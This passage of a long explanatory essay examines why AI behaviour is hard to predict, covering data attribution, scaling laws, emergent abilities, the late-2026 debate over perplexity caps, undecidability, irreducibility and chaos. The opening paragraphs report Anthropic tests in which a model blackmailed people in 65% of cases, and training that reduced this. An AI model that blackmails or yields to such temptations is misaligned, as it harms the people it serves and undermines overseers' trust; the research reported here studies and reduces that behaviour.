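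The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but about 10,000 of these reduced its failure rate only to 15%. When the researchers generated new responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to around 1%. They got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma. When they left out a final rewrite that brought each piece of advice closer to Anthropic's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

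In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These results make it hard to predict what training data will do from how closely the data resemble the situation of interest. The closest examples helped least at first. Enough of them could nearly eliminate the bad behaviour in the tests, but they did not reduce it in broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues found the better methods by trying many versions of the data and measuring the results. They say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

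### Tracing outputs back to training examples

Researchers might need less trial and error if they could work out which training examples cause which behaviour. Data attribution is the attempt to do this. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were missing or had a different weight in training.

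The direct method is to remove the example and train again, which is too slow to do for every example. Koh and Liang's influence functions give a shortcut. If a model has *n* training examples and we remove one, the weights shift by approximately

*H*⁻¹*g*/*n*

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the removed example. *H*, the Hessian, records how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move, and so how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for a test question then gives the change in the loss on that question.

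The lift that waits at the average floor learns only one number, so we can check the formula by hand. Suppose it has had 100 calls, with an average floor of 20, and we remove one from floor 90. Here *H* is 1 and *g* is 20 − 90 = −70, so the formula moves the lift down by 0.7 floors, to 19.3. The true average of the other 99 calls is 19.29. The approximation is less exact for neural networks, whose losses aren't simple bowls. For a small image network with 2,616 weights, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

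A common check on newer methods tests how well they forecast the results of training. *FrED* (2026) describes how researchers train models on many random parts of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each part, and see whether the totals rank the models' outputs correctly. This takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 single examples, with enough repeats to average out chance. Researchers therefore tend to check attribution on small models or a few cases. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 retrained copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), removing the 0.1% to 0.6% of examples that a new method picked raised the loss more than removing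 those picked by rival methods, but the retraining test covered only four pieces of text.

Attribution can currently forecast roughly how a small change to a known set of data would affect a model's answer to a known question. Larger changes are harder to forecast. Koh and Liang's formula assumes that the model changes little, and they left open the effect of removing a whole group of examples, such as all the patients from one hospital. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that score examples one at a time also ignore interactions between them. If two examples are nearly identical, each might seem unimportant because removing it would leave the other in place.

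Attribution is more useful for explaining a failure that someone has already noticed. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would soon return to hospital, after deliberately removing most of the children who had not returned. This left four children in the data, three of whom had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. Looking at its weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one for being a child. When Koh and Liang traced one of the mistakes back to the data, they found that the four children were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient.

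*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also describes explanation as the distinctive use of attribution, and warns that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next. Attribution has to start from a particular output. In principle, Betley and colleagues could have estimated beforehand how training on insecure code would affect a model's answer about ruling the world, but they would first have needed a reason to ask about that subject.

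## Scale and the sudden appearance of new capabilities

Before paying to train a large model, a company can train several small ones and extend the trend to predict how the large one will perform. This method predicts the model's average loss well, but its abilities much less well. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described a paradoxical combination in which loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear without warning.

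### How loss falls with scale

Formulas called scaling laws link a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + (*C*₀/*C*)^*α*

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *L*(*C*) is the average loss on text the model hasn't seen. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used, because even a perfect reader couldn't fully predict text. Researchers fit *C*₀ and *α* to the losses of small models, then use the formula to calculate the loss of a large one. The formula is a power law, so subtracting *L*∞ from the loss and plotting the rest against *C* on logarithmic scales gives a straight line.

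In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version of the formula without *L*∞ and estimated *α* at about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. Similar formulas hold for the number of weights and the amount of data, as long as the other ingredients don't run short.

OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on the same amount of text, so the version with 175 billion weights needed about 13 times as much computing as the one with 13 billion. By the formula, the larger version's loss should be about 12% lower. But Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 8% to 80% between the two, after staying below 1% in every version with fewer than 6 billion weights. Google DeepMind's Gopher improved in a similar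 jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

A model's average loss can fall predictably even when a particular skill appears suddenly, because any one skill is a tiny part of what the average covers. If sums make up one token in 100,000, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0.1 when it learns to add, its average loss drops by only 0.000019, too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average.

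### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such jumps and defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Some of its examples are skills, such as three-digit addition, and others are techniques that help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion weights. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks.

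Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the design of the network and suggested a different one, but Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion weights without any such change.

The number of weights isn't always the relevant measure of size. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's weights and a similar amount of training compute. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data can lower it.

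Wei and colleagues also infer from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. That is right if the forecaster has only the test score, because a series of scores near zero shows no trend to extend. But another measurement might show one. On six of the tasks where scores rose suddenly, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance.

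In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo built a general reply on this point, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
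|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises gradually and the last one rises sharply, though both describe the same models. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. At 80% success per step, a model is more likely than not to score zero on 50 questions, which would make it look unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the abilities that looked emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the jumps largely became gradual improvements with scale. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

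#### What the reply leaves open

The arithmetic explains the shape of a curve once the results are known, but a forecast also requires knowing how accurate each step will be in a model that doesn't exist yet. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies any mistake in that estimate. Suppose two models get 90% and 95% of steps right, and a forecaster guesses that the next one will halve the errors again, to reach 97.5%. The forecast for whole answers of 20 steps is then 60%. If the next model actually gets 96% or 99% of steps right, the true figure is 44% or 82%, so an error of 1.5 percentage points in step accuracy produces an error of 16 or 22 points in the forecast.

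Partial credit may also be the wrong thing to forecast. If an agent has to carry out 20 commands to move a customer's records, and one wrong command loses them, the owner doesn't care that it got 19 right. The jump from 12% to 82% is real for that owner, even if nothing inside the models changed abruptly.

Some jumps don't come from the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the "mirage" view. It is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump is an artefact, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that. Anyone who knows the minimum can also predict which networks will fail.

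A sudden change can still be predictable. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares new AI abilities to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature. Water changes abruptly at 0°C, and we can easily predict that it will. Someone who had only seen water between 10°C and 50°C could not, and developers are closer to that position when they try to predict what their next model will be able to do.

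#### Jumps between training runs

The random seed can also cause a jump in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that some jumps remain under smoother scoring and appear as a split between training runs, where some seeds produce a model with the ability and others produce one without it. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 when they trained many copies of small networks on tasks such as handling sequences longer than any in the training data.

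Suppose every training run ends with a score of either 5% or 95%, and the chance of the high score rises from one in ten for small models to nine in ten for large ones. The average over many runs rises steadily from 14% to 86%. But a company that trains one model of each size will probably see 5% and then 95%, and interpret the jump as a breakthrough. With enough small runs, a forecaster might learn the odds for the next size up, but still couldn't predict which score a particular run will get.

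### Forecasting test scores

Developers have had some success at forecasting particular skills. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The same report described a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task was to judge whether a bet had been sensible when, through luck, its outcome suggested the opposite.

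A model's average score across many tasks is again easier to forecast than its score on a single task. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by fitting curves to existing models' scores and extending them to models trained with ten times as much computing. His forecasts of the average score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks were off by a mean of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for single tasks. With an error that large, a model forecast to score 50% on a task could easily score 32% or 68%.

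A team led by Akshita Bhagia and Jiacheng Liu at the Allen Institute for AI did better in 2024 with a two-step method. They trained a "ladder" of small models using about 1% of the compute used for the two models they wanted to forecast, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They first used the ladder to predict the large models' loss on each task's correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. The forecasts were within 2 points for both models on four multiple-choice tasks, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

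The second step can go wrong even when the loss on the right answer is known, because a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong answers. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues gave this explanation in 2024. Suppose the shop's model gives "billing" a probability of 30% and "delivery" 25% for a billing complaint, so it picks the right desk. A larger model gives "billing" 35% and "delivery" 40%. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 1.05, but the larger model picks the wrong desk. To forecast the score, one has to forecast how much probability each tempting wrong answer will get.

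The successes may also be unrepresentative. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on how test scores change with loss, and found that the simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. A forecaster who finds a good fit on four tasks therefore has little reason to expect a good fit on a fifth.

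### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026, the leading developers began arguing about whether loss predicts enough to serve as a safety limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The measure applies after pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, and before post-training.

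On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed with a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. Under Pachocki's version, each lab would stop at a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

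Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, measured on code kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), nobody yet has tests for whatever those abilities will be.

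So the measure shows where on the scale something is likely to happen, but not what. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection as soon as the figures came out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes his reply that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had seen the models.

The dates were also hard to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to computing rather than to time, and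 so can't be used to predict when a company will buy more chips or find a better training method. The bend could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Although thezvi doubts this, OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, whose name is on the 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't register anything that a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic scores models on an internal capability index, and these are some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

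| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 well above o3 and expected almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

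The jump to o3 surprised mathematicians too. Kolt and colleagues recall that Terence Tao had expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI then announced that o3 solved over 25% of them, when earlier models had solved 2%. Tao could not have predicted such a jump from pretraining loss. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released.

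Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can change its measured loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. Labs also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' curves but not their heights. The third objection is that a cap on loss would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

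Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models could improve under such a cap, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading labs, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

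On the same index, Epoch AI also found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested which best predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models.

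Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That makes sense if the aim is to limit dangerous abilities, since loss only roughly tracks them. But loss has an advantage for forecasting, because it remained meaningful for OpenAI from GPT-3.5 onwards, while many tests became so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

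### Abilities that nobody has elicited

Pachocki's case for perplexity depends partly on the idea that later techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. If that is right, some abilities that look new were there earlier, but nobody had found out how to use them.

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they put "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, it solved 78.7%. The weights were the same both times, so anyone who had tested the model only the first way would have badly underestimated what it could already do.

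Forecasters can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet, so they have to rely on trends in loss or in the scores of smaller models. Anyone with access to an existing frozen model can test it, but they may not know which input brings out a given ability. One success proves that the model has the ability. If a prompt fails, a different one might still work.

Ganguli and colleagues stress that because a model accepts any text, its makers may be unaware of whole areas of competence until somebody happens to ask about them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for the game, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. The designers had in effect released all of GPT-3, and players discovered this by trying new inputs, without any increase in the model's size.

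Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they fine-tuned small models on a task, the ability appeared at a smaller scale than it did with prompting alone. They used this shift to forecast when models without the fine-tuning would acquire the ability, and in some cases they correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have it. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability covered a much larger gap, a thousandfold, but it relied on small models that already had some success. Snell's method is for tasks on which small models score no better than chance.

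### Weak emergence

Philosophers used the word "emergent" long before anyone applied it to language models. Mark Bedau gave one of the clearest definitions in 1997. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts, the rules governing them and external conditions, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. The 1,103 steps that the R-pentomino takes to stabilize in the Game of Life would be an example, provided that nobody can work out that number from the rules without running the game.

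Bedau's definition compares a whole with its parts, while Wei and colleagues compare small models with large ones. An ability can satisfy one definition and not the other. For example, small transformers can't do the retrieval task but larger ones can, which fits Wei and colleagues' definition. But if the required number of layers follows from the structure of the task, it can be found without a simulation, so the ability doesn't meet Bedau's definition.

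Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic that we understand completely, yet nobody can work out from the neurons which abilities the whole network will have. Havlík attributes this less to size than to the nonlinear way neurons combine their inputs and the sensitivity of training to its starting weights. If the layers were linear, any number of them would be equivalent to one, and the network could learn only simple patterns. Havlík also holds that emergent properties belong to a new level with its own laws, which Bedau's definition does not require.

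The opposing case starts with forecasts. If researchers can use a ladder of small models to predict a large model's score within 2 points, with 1% of the compute, then they can learn what the large model can do without training it. Nobody has shown that a similar shortcut is impossible for the abilities that still come as a surprise. Havlík's evidence is that researchers can't derive these abilities now, which doesn't rule out a better theory in a few years.

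A defender of weak emergence could answer that extending a curve isn't deriving anything. The ladder doesn't explain how billions of weights produce a right answer, and the forecast is a guess from similar cases, like predicting that the next kettle of water will boil. I think this answer succeeds, but it means that an ability can be weakly emergent even when people forecast it within 2 points, so calling it emergent doesn't tell us that it is unpredictable. The stronger claim that no shortcut of any kind exists is about computational irreducibility.

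### A very large table

Size alone does not make a system unpredictable, but it is easy to confuse with the things that come along with it. A multiplication table for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 has a trillion entries, about as many as a very large language model has weights, and anyone who can multiply can predict all of them. Extending the table to 9,999,999 makes it a hundred times larger, and the new entries are just as predictable.

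Filling the table with random numbers would make it unpredictable to anyone who couldn't look inside, but size wouldn't be the reason, since a table of ten random numbers would be just as hard to guess, entry by entry. Small systems can also be unpredictable, as are Turing's program, which fitted into 1,000 units of storage, and the R-pentomino, which has five squares.

Unlike the table, which gains only the entries someone writes into it, a neural network can gain skills that nobody put there when it is made bigger. Most of the unpredictability therefore comes from training, while size sets how much there is for training to find. The shop's two-weight sorter may send a late fee to the wrong desk, but it is too small to learn an unexpected skill such as addition.

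## Limits on prediction that would hold for a fully transparent system

According to several arguments, an engineer who understood every weight in a large language model as fully as anyone can understand the two weights in the complaint sorter would still fail to predict the model. These arguments draw on the theory of computation, the mathematics of chaos and the experience of losing to chess programs. Some rule out any single method that works for every program, while others rule out only a quick method or only a forecast of exact moves.

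### Programs that no method can judge

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. The proof supposes that such a program exists, calls it *H*, and uses it to build a troublemaker, *D*:

- *D* reads the text of a program and asks *H* whether that program would stop if someone gave it its own text as input.
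- If *H* answers that it would stop, *D* runs for ever. If *H* answers that it would run for ever, *D* stops.

When *D* is run on its own text, it runs forever if *H* outputs that it stops, and stops if *H* outputs that it runs forever. *H* is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Opacity isn't the cause, because *H* is given every line of *D*.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose someone had a method for telling whether any given program ever offers a refund. To find out whether some program *P* stops, they could write a new program that runs *P* without showing its output and then offers a refund. The new program offers a refund only if *P* stops, so the refund method would solve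 the halting problem.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made the same argument with harm to humans in place of the refund. They concluded that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is safe to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, accept the proof but think it is too general to block safety research. By the same reasoning, no general method can tell whether a program is a working calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. A developer needs a method that works for only one system, and can choose a system that is easy to judge.

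Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem to argue that AI is unpredictable, and quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who take such results to mean that we can't verify what code will do unless we run it. But running it doesn't settle the hard cases either, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

#### Frozen models and agents

The undecidability theorems don't apply to a frozen model that only answers prompts. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its replies have a maximum length, so it always stops. The context window limits prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, someone could run the model on all of them and settle any question about its replies.

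In practice, nobody could try every prompt of even 20 tokens. The problem is decidable, but there are about 10⁹⁴ such prompts, and a computer that had tried a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10²⁹.

Agents that can save notes and read them back can use more information than fits in the context window. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with unlimited outside memory can carry out any computation that any computer can. Whether such an agent will ever delete a database may be undecidable, meaning that no single method gives the right answer for every possible set of starting notes.

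The undecidability depends on the word "ever", which sets no time limit. If we know how the outside world will respond to the agent, we can decide whether it will delete the database within its first million commands by running a copy for that long. A real agent also has a finite disk, so without new input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Waiting for the repetition is impractical, because one gigabyte of memory allows 2^8,000,000,000 states. Cutting the agent off after an hour removes the undecidability completely but makes the database hardly any safer.

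Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nonetheless conclude that the burden of proof is on developers, who would have to show that a highly capable system's behaviour doesn't depend on arbitrary computations. They think nobody knows how to do this yet.

### Hard questions about every input

Some questions can be answered by a computer, but only after far too long. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking neural networks can raise such questions. They studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They asked whether any input in one given range produces an output in another. For example, a carmaker might ask whether any slight change to a picture of a stop sign makes a network classify it as a speed limit sign.

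The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, there are *n* switches, each on (1) or off (0), and a list of demands that name three switches each, such as "*a* is on, or *b* is on, or *c* is off". A unit that computes

max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*)

outputs 1 if the switches break this demand and 0 if they meet it. Build one such unit for every demand and add up their outputs, and the total is 0 only when the switches meet every demand. (A few extra units stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1.) So anyone who can tell whether this network ever outputs 0 can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

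We know what every unit in this network is for, and all the weights are 1 or −1. With 300 switches, though, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings to consider.

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues showed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Most researchers believe that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems. Whether one does is the P versus NP question, which was still open when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

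#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers often assumed more than that no quick method exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that there is some fixed number *c* above 0 for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double that minimum.

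In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its models, that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that its algorithm needs. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. Divide the exponent by *n* and the result shrinks towards 0 as the puzzle grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that someone might propose. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published a refutation of its own within days. An internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October with no human input.

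Any argument that used the hypothesis to show that checking some type of network must take exponential time therefore no longer works. Its conclusion might still be true, as Fortnow points out about the hypothesis's other consequences. Network checking is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

The new algorithm doesn't make anything easier to check in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that existing puzzle-solving programs use. He also notes that it brings no improvement on some other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into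 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating large neural networks into 3-SAT would probably cause the same difficulty, since every addition inside the network would need its own variables.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. If P and NP differ, no quick method works for every network, but a particular network may be easy to check, and some verification tools work on useful networks. NP-completeness also doesn't make a single reply hard to predict, because running a network on one input is quick.

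### Simple rules without a known shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if finding the result of a single run takes about as much computing as the run itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has promoted the idea since the 1980s, and his favourite example is a program called rule 30.

Rule 30 colours a grid one row at a time. Each new cell depends on the cells to its upper left, directly above it and to its upper right. If these are *p*, *q* and *r*, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the new cell is the remainder when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is divided by 2. If the first row has a single black cell, the column starting from that cell runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black, and it never seems to settle into a pattern.

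Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in this column are black, very nearly half. He tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column and found nothing that helped predict it. For many years his company's software used rule 30 to generate random numbers.

A shortcut for a rule like this is plausible, because rule 150, which is the same rule without the *qr*, has one. Under rule 150, a cell in the column next to the middle one is black if its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. The number 1,000,000 ends in six zeros in binary, so we can tell that the cell in that row is white without working out the 999,999 rows above it.

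Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about rule 30's middle column. One is whether finding the *n*th cell always takes an amount of work at least proportional to *n*. He suspects that it does and that rule 30 is irreducible. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* lists all three questions as still open seven years later. Irreducibility is therefore a conjecture even for rule 30, its best-known example, though Yampolskiy states it as a settled fact about complex programs.

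#### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The function has no learned weights, its full description is public and takes up a few pages, and it always gives the same string for the same text. Yet nobody knows how to predict even one character of the string better than chance without doing the calculation. A system can therefore be unpredictable in this way without learning, scale, secrecy or randomness.

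Nobody has proved that hash functions are secure either, and confidence in them rests largely on experts' failure to break them. AI models have recently had some success against other parts of cryptography. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models found flaws in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. In July Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considers this no threat to the full cipher and thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant. Neither report is about hash functions, but "no shortcut" means that nobody has found one so far, and many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same basis.

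#### Language models have some shortcuts

A large language model's computation is at least partly reducible, because a smaller model can predict some of its output. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues reported in 2023 that this made a model two to three times faster without changing what it wrote. It works because many tokens are easy to guess, such as those that end a common phrase. The tokens the small model gets wrong may be the ones people care about most, but this would have to be measured for each model.

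Coarse forecasts can also succeed where exact ones fail. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable once we ignore the small details. The same may be true of rule 30, where the next billion cells will probably be about half black even if nobody can predict the colour of any one cell.

### Chaos

A chaotic process magnifies small differences until they dominate. The logistic map, a formula that biologists have used as a simple model of animal populations, does this when its setting *r* equals 4. The formula replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with

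4*x*(1 − *x*)

and then repeats the calculation on the result. Here is what happens from two nearby starting values:

| Step | Starting from 0.51 | Starting from 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

Someone who had measured the starting value only to the nearest hundredth could say almost nothing about step 10.

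People sometimes treat chaos and irreducibility as the same thing, but this formula has a shortcut. Write *x* as sin²*θ*. The next value is then 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*), so after *n* steps the value is

sin²(2ⁿ*θ*)

and we can jump straight to any step we like. What we can't do is get away with a rough measurement. Any error in *θ* doubles at each step, so after 10 steps it is 1,024 times as large. The angles for 0.51 and 0.52 start 0.01 apart and end up about 10 apart, which is more than three full cycles of the sin² curve. To forecast one step further ahead with the same accuracy, a forecaster has to measure the start twice as precisely.

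A prompt consists of particular tokens, so unlike a measurement, it can be known exactly. Chaos therefore doesn't stop anyone from working out a frozen model's reply to a known prompt, unless rounding errors change the text, as they did in Thinking Machines' Feynman experiment.

Chaos is a more serious problem for a robot, which measures its surroundings through cameras and other sensors, and for any agent whose surroundings are chaotic. Even then, chaos mostly spoils detailed forecasts. For example, the logistic map spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run from almost any starting value, so predicting that fraction doesn't require measuring the starting value.

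### Systems more capable than the forecaster

Yampolskiy's main argument doesn't need the theory of computation. His proof, from 2019, goes like this:

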